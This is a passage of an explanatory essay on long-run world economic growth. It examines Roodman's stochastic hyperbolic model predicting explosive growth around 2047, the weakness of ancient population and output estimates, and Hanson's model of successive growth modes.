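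To see why this prevents an explosion, suppose the number of workers and the level of technology stay constant while people keep buying machines. Each new machine adds less to output than the one before, because there are fewer workers per machine. But every machine wears out, so the cost of repairs and replacements rises with the number of machines. Eventually the whole investment budget goes on repairs and replacements, and the economy stops growing. Adding human capital slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

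If labor and technology are growing, capital can grow too, but it can't grow faster than the two combined for long. Suppose that each year the number of workers rises by 1% and better technology makes each worker 1% more effective. The economy then settles at about 2% growth, however large it gets. Roodman compares technology in this model to an anchor dragging along the seabed, which limits the ship's speed without stopping it.

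Solow found infinite output hard to take seriously. He remarked that saying a quantity will eventually exceed any bound is quite different from saying it will do so "before Christmas." His model also fitted the fairly steady growth of income per person in industrial countries, and it left where technology comes from to later research. But the model produces steady growth because Solow assumed that technology improves at a steady rate. Taken literally, this assumption means that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves, even though richer societies spend more on research.

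When Roodman makes all the inputs endogenous, constant positive growth is possible only for exact combinations of parameter values that he considers unrealistic. Otherwise the economy either explodes or shrinks toward nothing. Steady growth is much easier to get when at least one important input is exogenous.

Davidson looked at economists' papers that project GWP to 2100 and assume growth will continue roughly as it has recently. All of them treated labor as exogenous, often using United Nations population projections, and most treated technology the same way. Their forecasts of steady growth therefore add little to the evidence from the recent trend itself. The assumption about labor is easier to defend than the one about technology, because in rich countries higher output no longer leads people to have more children.

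## How does a random growth model arrive at 2047?

A model of an economy with four inputs has too many unknowns to estimate from a few dozen rough figures for world output, so Roodman fitted a single equation for GWP to the data. He thought this was acceptable because, mathematically, each input in an economy with several self-reinforcing inputs comes to follow something close to the simple hyperbolic equation as the economy approaches its explosion.

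He added randomness to that equation, partly because he hoped infinite output would turn out to be possible but not inevitable. The fitted model still makes infinite output almost certain, with a median date of 2047.

### Twelve thousand years of output

The series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people producing $400 each, which is Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Gross world product (GWP) was therefore $1.6 billion, in 1990 dollars. By 2019, 7.6 billion people were producing about $9,700 each, or $73.6 trillion in total, 46,000 times as much. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so for most of the period output grew mainly because the population grew.

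Roodman has figures going back a million years but prefers to start in 10,000 BCE. The older numbers are especially conjectural, and he doubts that one equation can cover human life before and after the emergence of language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago. After 1950 he has a figure for every year but prefers to use one per decade, plus 2019, because booms and slumps in annual data could look like a tendency for growth to slow when output is high, which would bias B downward. These choices leave 35 observations.

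He plots output on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, and time on a scale where 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 are equally far apart. On these axes the hyperbolic equation is a straight line. The data lie close to that line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it.

### Why not draw a curve and call the rest error?

The 1960 doomsday paper drew a smooth curve through its population estimates and treated the gaps between the curve and the estimates as errors. But some of the gaps reflect real events with lasting effects, so it isn't reasonable to treat them all as mistakes in measurement.

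Suppose a plague destroys a third of world output. If each year's gap from the curve is independent of the last, the economy is expected to be back on the curve a year later. In a hyperbolic economy with B = 0.55, the loss lowers the growth rate by about a fifth. The time left until the singularity is 1/(B · g), so it rises by a quarter, for example from 800 years to 1,000. A shock that raises output by half would instead cut the 800 years to 640.

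Because each shock changes all later growth, histories that start out identical spread far apart, and a few lucky ones get far ahead of the rest. The range of possible levels of output at any date therefore has a long upper tail, unlike the usual bell curve of errors.

Kremer's regression avoids part of this problem by predicting growth in each period from the population at the start of that period, but it doesn't account for how shocks compound within a period. The gaps between Roodman's observations range from nine to 5,000 years, so he needed a model whose predictions are consistent over any length of time.

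### The equation

The branch of mathematics that handles continuous random change is stochastic calculus, which Kiyosi Itô developed in the mid-twentieth century and which economists use to price stock options. Roodman's equation is

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Here Y is GWP in billions of dollars, dY is its change over a very short time dt, and dW is a random step that is as likely to be up as down. Over a full year, the random steps add up to a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Dividing by Y turns the equation into one for the growth rate:

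dY/Y = (s · Y^B + δ) dt + σ · Y^(B/2) dW

The part before dt is the expected growth rate, and the part before dW is the size of the shocks. Without δ and σ, this is the equation from the first section.

| Parameter | What it controls | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | pace of growth from reinvested output | 0.000147 | 0.000058 |
| B | response of the growth rate to size | 0.552 | 0.049 |
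| δ | growth or decay that doesn't depend on size | −0.000034 | 0.000127 |
| σ | size of random shocks | 0.0046 | 0.0009 |

The value of s combines how much output people reinvest with how much that investment achieves. A low value could mean that people near subsistence invested little or that their investments achieved little.

The parameter δ accounts for tools wearing out, skills fading and people dying. Its estimated value is a loss of 0.003% a year, which is far too slow for tools or buildings. Roodman suggests that such a low rate can make sense if ideas are the stock that matters in the long run. The standard error is nearly four times the estimate, so the true value could easily be zero.

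He chose the form of the shock term because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random history has been. It seems to overstate the randomness of recent decades. The term makes percentage shocks larger as the economy grows, so with the fitted values, the standard deviation of a year's growth rises from about 0.5 percentage points in 10,000 BCE to 10 percentage points in 2019. In his own annual series, growth from 2001 to 2019 had a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points.

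### How the estimates are made

The equation is easier to handle after substituting X = Y^(−B). In the simple hyperbolic equation, the time left until the singularity is X/(s · B), so X works like a countdown, and output becomes infinite when it reaches zero. In the random version, shocks lengthen or shorten the countdown. With the fitted values, a typical year's shock moves it by roughly 30 years in 10,000 BCE, but by only about a year and a half in 2019.

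William Feller worked out in 1951 how a variable like X is distributed at any later date, given its value now. Roodman uses Feller's formula to calculate how probable each observation was given the one before it, such as the figure for 1600 given the figure for 1500. He combines the results for the whole series, giving the oldest figures about a third as much weight as modern ones because they are so uncertain. A computer then searches for the parameter values that make the recorded history most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation.

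### What the fitted model predicts

Once he has the four numbers, Roodman can generate alternative histories by starting at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and drawing new shocks. In one of the twenty he plots, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE. In others it is still finite in 5000 CE. The median date is 1527.

When he generates 10,000 histories, actual GWP stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is not a demanding test, because the histories are spread so widely. The median explosion date is 1527, so half the histories have reached infinity by then, and the 50th percentile is infinite from that year on. The 1527 date also doesn't count as a near miss for the industrial revolution, since its standard error is more than 3,000 years.

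When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

Roodman posted the technical paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but its title page is dated June 2020 and its data end in 2019. It gives the same two median dates as his 2020 essay, but one figure differs. For a history starting in 10,000 BCE, the chance that growth never explodes is 1 in 100 million in the essay and about 1 in 6 billion in the paper.

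These tiny probabilities depend on the form of the equation, in which output must either become infinite or decay toward zero and cannot grow steadily forever. The likelier outcome depends on whether output starts above or below the level at which reinvestment just offsets decay. In the preferred fit, that level is only $69 million a year, about a millionth of the world economy in 2019. The probabilities therefore measure how unlikely a collapse to nothing would be if the equation were true, not the chance that the equation is false.

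The results change when he uses more of the data:

| Data used | B | Median date, from 2019 | Chance of never exploding, from the first date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 1 in 6 billion |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |

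The last column ranges from near zero to near certainty because the break-even level is hard to estimate. In the bottom row, that level is $77 million, and the economy of a million years ago starts below it, at $50 million. Human civilization was therefore very unlikely to develop in that version of the model. Starting from 2019, however, all four versions make an explosion practically certain and put the median date between 2041 and 2073.

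Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the date. Roodman lowered the whole series, changing the earliest figures by a factor of 2.7 and the latest by about 1%, and the median moved only from 2047 to 2050. Raising the series by the same factors moved it to 2043. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact curve either. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that many other simple curves fitted to the same data also reach 30% growth within a few decades.

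The equation does much worse with other series. Fitted to world population, it gives a median date of 2175, because population growth has slowed. Fitted to income per person, which barely changed for millennia and then shot up, it produces histories that typically explode before 6600 BCE. Roodman had warned that the equation suits total output better than income per person, since people don't reinvest a ratio in itself. But total output also grew slowly for a long time and then rose suddenly, though the pattern is less extreme.

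### Does the model pass its own test?

A model fitted to the whole record will tend to match it, so Roodman also ran a harder test. He fitted the model only to the data up to 1700 and simulated forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. He repeated this test for other dates, each time using only the earlier data.

Output was also above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the early growth of the industrial revolution. In 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019, output was at low percentiles, though the technical paper describes the low results as starting in 1960. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly from 0 to 100% and be independent of each other. The chance that any given three in a row would all be above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand.

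The final version of the model, which uses all the data, shows the same pattern. The table compares the growth rate implied by its fitted values at the start of each period with the average growth in Roodman's series.

| Period | Expected growth at start | Recorded growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 CE | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| 1600–1700 | 0.37% | 0.13% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
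| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

Growth was nearly three times the expected rate in 1870–1913 and in the 1950s, then fell further and further below it. A test of the preferred fit also finds that neighboring errors are related (p = 0.007).

In the equation, a shock permanently changes the level of output but doesn't make another shock in the same direction more likely. In the industrial revolution, however, whatever made output unexpectedly high in 1820 was still pushing it up in 1870 and 1913, as one would expect if growth sped up in a few large jumps. The recent shortfall has also lasted for decades. Roodman concludes that the industrial revolution was more than random variation around a smooth trend, and that his model leaves much out.

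This suggests that the range of 2031 to 2063 is too narrow. The standard errors are calculated as if the 35 observations were independent. If high results tend to follow high ones and low results follow low ones, the observations provide less information than 35 independent ones would.

The range shows only how precisely the data determine the median date, assuming the equation is right. It does not include the randomness of future growth. Even if all four estimates were exact, Feller's formula would put 95% of simulated futures between about 2038 and 2062. The range also does not account for choices such as how to treat the years after 1950. Using annual data for those years moves the median by 26 years, more than the stated margin of 16.

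The forecast also starts from a growth rate that is too high, about twice the actual rate, because growth in the equation depends only on the level of output. Davidson later forced the model to start from observed growth, which delayed its dates by decades.

As a robustness check, Roodman cut his series off in 2000, to compare it with Bradford DeLong's, and fitted the model again. The median explosion date was 2031. Adding the figures for 2010 and 2019 moved it to 2047, so 19 more years of data delayed the predicted explosion by 16 years. Newer data would probably delay it further, because a curve that becomes infinite in 2047 has growth of about 9% a year by the end of 2026, and the world economy is growing far more slowly than that.

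### What to make of infinity

Davidson includes infinite output in his list of objections to explosive growth. One could go further and argue that any model that predicts something impossible should be discarded, because a model that is certain to be wrong about 2047 shouldn't be trusted about 2040 either.

Roodman replies that a model that predicts an infinity may still work within a limited range. He compares such a model to classical physics, which fails near the speed of light but describes slower motion very well. Exponential growth can't continue forever either, yet few people reject exponential models for that reason. He prefers to ask which factors missing from the equation would start to matter as growth sped up.

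The equation's omissions include time lags. It treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly. Roodman thinks this may be accurate enough when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour. Real inventions take time to adopt, so output would never become infinite, though he argues that it could still become "stupendously big."

A lag of a few hours would make no practical difference to the forecast, because with B = 0.55, growth reaches 1% an hour only about a week before the singularity. But if important inventions take ten years to spread, the equation becomes doubtful once the economy doubles every ten years, which happens at 7% growth. The fitted curve was already at that rate in 2019.

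Another omission is the natural world. Production needs energy, and the supply is limited by what arrives from the sun and the earth's interior. Roodman's earlier simulation, the one that exploded around 1800, included a fixed stock of natural resources, which slowed growth without preventing the explosion. In a new version he lets the stock change:

dR/dt = 0.001 · R − 0.01 · Y

The resource stock R starts at 1 and renews at 0.1% a year, while each unit of output uses up 0.01 units of R. While the economy is small, the stock renews faster than it is used, so resources slowly build up and the takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier than before. But once output exceeds a tenth of the stock, the stock begins to shrink. By then output is growing explosively, so resources run out quickly and output falls to zero.

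This simulation partly answers the objection by showing that a model can accelerate like the historical record without ever reaching infinity. The infinity in a simpler version is therefore not a good reason to reject every model of this kind. The simulation has little value as a forecast of collapse, because Roodman chose the depletion rate for illustration and the simulated people keep using up resources at the same rate per unit of output until nothing is left. Real people might switch to other sources of energy or repair some of the damage. Roodman makes the same criticism himself. It also applies to the explosion, because the model fixes the rates at which people reinvest.

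He concludes that infinity is a sign of instability, and takes this as a reason to consider a wider range of futures than standard growth theory does, including pandemics, nuclear winter and disasters caused by AI. This claim is much weaker than a predicted date and better supported, because it requires only that B be above zero. When he compares the fitted model with one in which expected growth is constant, he can decisively reject constant growth.

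The forecast depends on how far along the curve the equation still holds. On the median path, growth passes 30% a year around 2041, when output is about fifteen times its 2019 level. That would be extraordinary, but output would still be far from infinite, so the impossibility of infinite output doesn't rule it out. The recent record is a better reason to doubt the forecast. Between 1980 and 2019, expected growth in the fitted model doubled from 3.5% to 7.1% a year, while recorded growth, averaged over each decade, stayed between 3% and 4%.

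## How far can estimates of ancient population and output be trusted?

Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people producing $400 each. Modern scholars had no records of either number, so they chose values that seemed plausible. They chose most of the other figures before 1500 in much the same way.

### Where do the population figures come from?

Most of the population estimates come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Kremer and Roodman both used it for the period from 10,000 BCE until the twentieth century. For earlier dates, both used three estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Deevey's figure of 1 million people for 300,000 BCE is a density of 0.012 people per square kilometer multiplied by 85 million square kilometers of inhabited land. A 1984 estimate by Kenneth Weiss looks no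 more reliable, because his paper gives 0.5 million people, while Roodman found that the density and land area in it imply 9.65 million.

Other compilers' world totals rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date. The main exception is around 5000 BCE, when one estimate is about eight times the rest. DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, warns that this agreement doesn't mean the estimates are correct, "just that they are the same." Compilers usually start from earlier compilations and adjust them. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, doubts that any of the series are truly independent and notes that many fairly recent ones contain estimates made 40 to 100 years ago.

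Some compilers acknowledged how little evidence they had. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben explained that he collected published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and "extended it into the past." For dates before 10,000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones relied partly on the density of present-day gorilla populations.

HYDE, a database of past population and land use, is the newest of the widely used series. Newberry prefers it to the others, but finds its figures for the period before the mid-twentieth century essentially identical to those of McEvedy and Jones. HYDE's compilers give error ranges, based partly on their own judgment, of 5% either way in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in 1 CE and 95% in 10,000 BCE. They also offer a more cautious set twice as wide.

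Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE are especially weak. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces them to a single speculative paragraph. They also look like the product of a rule of thumb, since world population doubles or nearly doubles every thousand years, from 7 million in 4000 BCE to 14, 27 and then 50 million.

### Output before 1800

Estimates of ancient output are population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person, usually close to subsistence. In an essay from the Hoover Institution, the economist Robert Lucas says we don't need records to know roughly what a farmer plowing behind an ox earned. No society had sustained growth before about 1750, so he infers that incomes everywhere stayed between $400 and $800 a year.

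Roodman uses Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. For other dates between 10,000 BCE and 1500, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. This assumption probably gives the wrong direction for the change in income after the Black Death. In his series, income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, but historians think that average income in Europe rose after the plague.

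DeLong instead estimated early incomes from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this relation to Kremer's population growth rates for earlier periods. Roodman objects that the relation comes from a time when economies were escaping Malthusian conditions, so it may not hold for earlier economies that were still stuck in those conditions. The two methods even give opposite results on whether people got richer or poorer in the first millennium.

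| Year | Income per person, Maddison | Income per person, DeLong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $467 | $404 |
| 1000 | $453 | $494 |
| 1500 | $566 | $512 |

These disagreements about income per person have little effect on estimates of total output, because population doubled almost seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, while income per person grew by only about half a doubling. But this also means that fitting a curve to early output is nearly the same test as fitting one to early population, and is subject to the same errors.

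Even the estimates with some evidence behind them have very little. According to *GDP*, an article in Asterisk, all the incomes that the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, gives for 1 CE come from one 2009 paper on the Roman Empire. For Egypt, that paper relies on a single wheat price from the mid-first to mid-second centuries. It estimates that the average person consumed the equivalent of 680 kg of wheat a year. Subsistence is about 390 kg, which the paper values at $400 in 1990 dollars, so income comes to about $700. The estimate is for the middle of the second century, but the database lists it under the year 1.

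The economic historian Gregory Clark called Maddison's figures for the years before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages." He argued that the medieval incomes were too low, since English laborers in the 1440s earned several times a subsistence income. Researchers have since produced better figures for Britain, but no better figures exist for most of the world. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, updated in July 2026, still draws on Maddison's database.

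Growth since 1800 is hard to measure for a different reason, which is that many goods didn't exist before. By standard methods, American real wages rose about 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. When William Nordhaus allowed for better goods, such as electric light in place of candles, he estimated a rise of about 40-fold on cautious assumptions and 190-fold on generous ones. DeLong's preferred series multiplies growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary. Over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. The adjustment makes the modern acceleration look larger, so leaving it out is conservative.

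### What is wrong with the country figures?

*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2023), by an economic historian at Yale, is the most detailed criticism of McEvedy and Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and neither he nor Jones hid how rough the numbers were. They wrote in their introduction, "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Guinnane mainly blames the economists who later treated the numbers as data.

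McEvedy and Jones estimate Burma's population back to 400 BCE, though they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871. They found no useful figures for Afghanistan before the twentieth century, so they gave it half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. They give Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800 without explaining why. For 35% of countries, their estimates exactly double between the years 1 and 1000.

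England is a good place to check the book's estimates because parish registers and an early census allow better ones. The historians Wrigley and Schofield started from the 1841 census and worked backward using births, deaths and estimated migration. The table compares their growth rates with the book's for England and Wales.

| Period | McEvedy and Jones | Wrigley and Schofield |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
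| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

McEvedy and Jones missed half a century in which the population shrank slightly, and they show growth slowing after 1700, when it was speeding up. This country is one of the best documented in the world, and most of the periods that matter for the long-run growth argument are much earlier.

Rounding adds further error. Portugal grows from 900,000 people in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, an increase of 39%. But McEvedy and Jones rounded populations below a million to the nearest 100,000 and those between 1 and 10 million to the nearest 250,000. Guinnane calculates that the unrounded increase could be anything from 19% to 58%. (The rounding rules actually allow slightly more, from 18% to 62%.)

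Guinnane argues that such errors aren't the harmless noise economists often take them for. If errors are random and unrelated to the true values, errors in the quantity a researcher wants to explain only make the results less precise. Random errors in an explanatory variable tend to hide its effect, as they would in Kremer's regression, so a researcher who still finds an effect can be fairly confident in it. But McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones, so the size of the error depends on the size of the population. In Guinnane's simulations, the rounding errors were detectably correlated with population in 72% to 94% of trials. Errors copied from Iran to Afghanistan also aren't independent of each other.

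Circular reasoning is a more serious problem. McEvedy and Jones often started from their view of a country's economy and asked how many people it could have supported. For Poland before the fourteenth century, they relied on general ideas about likely population densities. Maddison adopted their figures for Africa because they "assumed a more dynamic growth process." Estimates of economic growth based on these populations therefore partly reflect what McEvedy and Jones already believed about growth.

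Guinnane tested whether this mattered by rerunning a well-known study in which Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian found that the arrival of the potato raised population in the Old World. Their data included 47 African countries, but McEvedy and Jones cover Africa with only 12 regions, so many of the countries are fragments of a region and have its growth rate. When Guinnane removed these fragments in Africa, the estimated effect of the potato fell only from 0.033 to 0.030, but it was no longer statistically significant. When he removed them on every continent, the estimate rose to 0.058 and was significant again. The potato may well have raised population, but the estimated size of its effect depends heavily on which invented observations one keeps.

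Some of these problems are smaller for world totals, which the growth argument uses. Rounding a total of 170 million people to the nearest 5 million changes it by at most 1.5%. But if McEvedy and Jones gave many countries the same wrong growth rate, the errors don't cancel in the world total.

They also expected the world total to follow a particular curve, and defended their low figure for the year 1 by saying it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth." Anyone who uses their series to test whether ancient growth was exponential or hyperbolic is therefore partly testing an assumption they made in 1978.

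### How much depends on the early figures?

The table shows population growth in Kremer's series, calculated from the copy in DeLong's paper.

| Period | Population, start to end (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 5 to 7 | 0.03% |
| 4000–1000 BCE | 7 to 50 | 0.07% |
| 1000–500 BCE | 50 to 100 | 0.14% |
| 500 BCE–1 CE | 100 to 170 | 0.11% |
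| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 425 to 610 | 0.18% |
| 1700–1900 | 610 to 1,625 | 0.49% |

Between 4000 BCE and 1500, population rose about 60-fold. With B = 1, the growth rate should have risen 60-fold too, and with Roodman's value of 0.55 it should have risen about tenfold. Instead, the growth rate fluctuated without a clear trend. Nearly all of the acceleration happened before 4000 BCE or after 1500.

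Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to population figures up to 1700 and found that B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range is consistent with exponential or moderately hyperbolic growth, but it excludes Kremer's value of 1. When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, B came out above zero, mostly because of the very slow growth in the table's first row. He doesn't rely on either result because he thinks the data are too poor.

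The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who commented on Garfinkel's review, prefers to compare average growth rates over very long periods. Suppose output grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, over the previous ten thousand years. If income per person was constant, population would have grown by the same factor, from only 13,000 people in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1. Estimates of early population are poor, but not poor enough to make that starting figure plausible, so growth before the year 0 must have been slower on average than growth afterward.

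That comparison includes the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when growth had already picked up. If the comparison stops at 1500, the answer depends on the population estimate for the year 1. Christiano points out that if the economy only doubled between 0 and 1500, the same rate implies roughly 100-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years, which is quite believable. The next table keeps Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE and 1500 and changes only the one for the year 1.

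| Population in year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Growth per year, 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 255 million (1.5 times Kremer) | 0.042% | 0.034% |

If the true population was 36% higher than Kremer's figure, growth didn't accelerate between these two periods. If it was 50% higher, growth slowed down. Both values are well within HYDE's range for that year, and Kremer's figure is the one that McEvedy and Jones set low to fit their curve.

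Christiano accepts that discarding the figures removes one piece of evidence for steady acceleration, but he adds that doing so also removes evidence against it. The slow growth estimated for the first millennium, which may not be real, is one of the main things a hyperbolic curve has trouble explaining.

The projected explosion date is less sensitive to early errors. It hardly moved when Roodman lowered or raised his whole series, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. When he used DeLong's output figures instead, with both series cut off in 2000, B fell from 0.60 to 0.52 and the date moved from 2031 to 2022. These tests are fairly mild, though. The first moves all the early figures in the same direction, so it doesn't show what would happen if only the figure for year 1 were wrong.

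Errors in the ancient data barely change the forecast date, because it depends mostly on recent output, which statisticians have measured well. The errors do more to weaken the case for believing the equation, which is that it supposedly described growth for thousands of years before anyone used it to make a forecast.

### Can other evidence replace the guesses?

Archaeologists have tried to estimate ancient population by counting how many radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and bone, come from each period in a region, on the assumption that more people left more remains. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) used this method in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* and found that population grew at about 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years. This matches the average in Kremer's series between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. They also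 found that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers living at the same time.

A steady 0.04% is hard to reconcile with hyperbolic growth. In Kremer's data, population rose about 42-fold over those ten thousand years, which should have made growth about eight times as fast with B = 0.55. But a long-term average can hide large swings. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) finds regional growth rates mostly below 0.5% a year, with repeated booms and busts. Earlier, coarser studies had found one strong growth phase in Europe between about 6200 and 5200 BCE, but the newer reconstruction shows two booms with almost no growth between them.

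The number of dated remains also depends on what survived and where archaeologists dug. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024) reports that Southern Asia has many dates between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and none before or after, and attributes the gaps to research bias. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021), a study of prehistoric Japan, identifies a more basic problem, which is that researchers are often vague about what event each dated sample represents. For example, a village that starts building in wood might leave more charcoal without having more people.

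Radiocarbon evidence also ends too early to settle the question about the year 1. A 2023 study, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, used 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites in the central Mediterranean. It found a boom that peaked around 5500 BCE, then about a thousand years of decline, and strong growth again after 2200 BCE. From roughly 900 to 700 BCE onward, the pattern is hard to interpret because archaeologists use radiocarbon less systematically for periods after prehistory. Garfinkel gives about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon curves are almost useless for deciding whether growth was hyperbolic. Christiano trusts them less than Garfinkel does, especially for periods when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind.

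Genetic evidence has a different limitation, because it measures only the effective population, roughly the number of people in each period whose descendants are alive today. This can be far smaller than the number alive at the time. Geneticists estimate it by working out when mutations arose. A 2011 study that Newberry cites found that population growth became five times as fast with the invention of agriculture. This supports an acceleration at the start of farming, but Newberry considers the method too imprecise to trace world population over thousands of years.

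Chinese censuses are the best of the substitutes, because officials actually counted people or households. When the demographer John Durand graded Colin Clark's population estimates from A to D, China's were the only ones before 1750 to get better than a C. Christiano thinks China's is the only dataset that could provide evidence by itself, and he expects Roodman's model to fit it better than a series of exponential curves, though he hadn't run the comparison. However, Garfinkel recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at that time differed by up to 15%. China is also only one country, and its wars and changes of dynasty may provide little evidence about the rest of the world.

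Several recent papers fit new curves to the compiled world totals, but a more elaborate curve adds no information about the past. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) finds that growth became 4.6 times as fast after 4700 BCE and that population then stayed level from 100 BCE to 500 CE. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, concludes that there was no stagnation. Yakovenko divides the Our World in Data figures into four stages and fits a different equation to each. The underlying numbers are so uncertain that the change in growth rate at 4700 BCE could easily come from a compiler's choice of round numbers.

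### What survives?

The evidence that population growth accelerated after 1500 doesn't depend on any of the ancient figures. In Kremer's series, population grew by about 0.34% a year between 1500 and 1900. If it had always grown at that rate before reaching 425 million in 1500, only one person would have been alive in about 4400 BCE, when people in fact already lived on every continent except Antarctica. Even if the true population in 1500 was 1.5 times as large, which would lower growth after 1500 to 0.23% a year, that date would move back only to about 7200 BCE. Average growth before 1500 must therefore have been several times slower than growth after it.

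Garfinkel notes that population figures for most of the world are rough guesses until 1800, so the exact shape of the rise is unclear even after 1500. Before 1500, the evidence fits a slow acceleration, a roughly constant growth rate, or long flat stretches broken by bursts of growth.

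## Did growth speed up continuously or in a few jumps?

The poor data from before 1500 are consistent with at least three accounts of how growth got so much faster. Roodman and Christiano think it accelerated continuously, with a lot of random variation. The economist Robin Hanson divides history into a few eras of steady growth, each over a hundred times faster than the one before. Garfinkel leans toward a single change around the industrial revolution, and he believes most prominent economic historians hold this view too.

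### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modeled world output since 2 million BCE as a sum of exponential curves. The figures here come from his May 2000 revision.

A sum of steady curves can produce a jump in total growth even though each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. If 99% of an economy grows at 0.1% a year and the other 1% grows at 5%, total growth is 0.15%. After 50 years, the fast part makes up a tenth of output and total growth is 0.6%. After 100 years, it makes up more than half and total growth is 2.8%.

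World output needed four curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson had no natural interpretation for the 58-year curve. It seemed to be there only because the industrial transition was too gradual for a simple sum. He therefore replaced addition with a more flexible formula that economists use for combining inputs:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode of growth and y the new one. With a = 1 the formula is ordinary addition. A higher value makes the switch more sudden, and a value just above zero makes it very slow. Three curves are now enough:

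| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

For the switch from hunting to farming, a is 2.4. Hanson suggests this switch was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For the switch to industry, a is only 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

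The 2020 date means the world is only halfway through the industrial transition. A doubling time of 6.3 years is growth of about 11% a year, but *a* is so low that the economy takes centuries to reach that rate. The fitted values imply growth of about 2.5% in 1900, 5% in 2000 and 7.7% in 2100, even if no new mode appears. Actual growth from 2000 to 2019 was about 4.4%, including the 0.7 points that DeLong's series, which Hanson used, adds for new goods. The recent slowdown therefore counts against Hanson's preferred model too, though less heavily than against Roodman's.

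### When would the next mode arrive?

The farming economy doubled its output about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 144 times as fast as the farming economy. Hanson adds an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, about 150 times as long as the hunting economy took to double. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these factors, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

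For the date, he assumes that the industrial era will last through as many doublings as an earlier era did. The answer depends on which era he uses and how he counts:

| Method | Possible dates for the next transition |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, counting doublings of world output | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 |
| Flexible formula, counting doublings of world output | 1976, 1996, 2072 |
| Flexible formula, counting doublings of the leading mode | 2067, 2075, 2120 |

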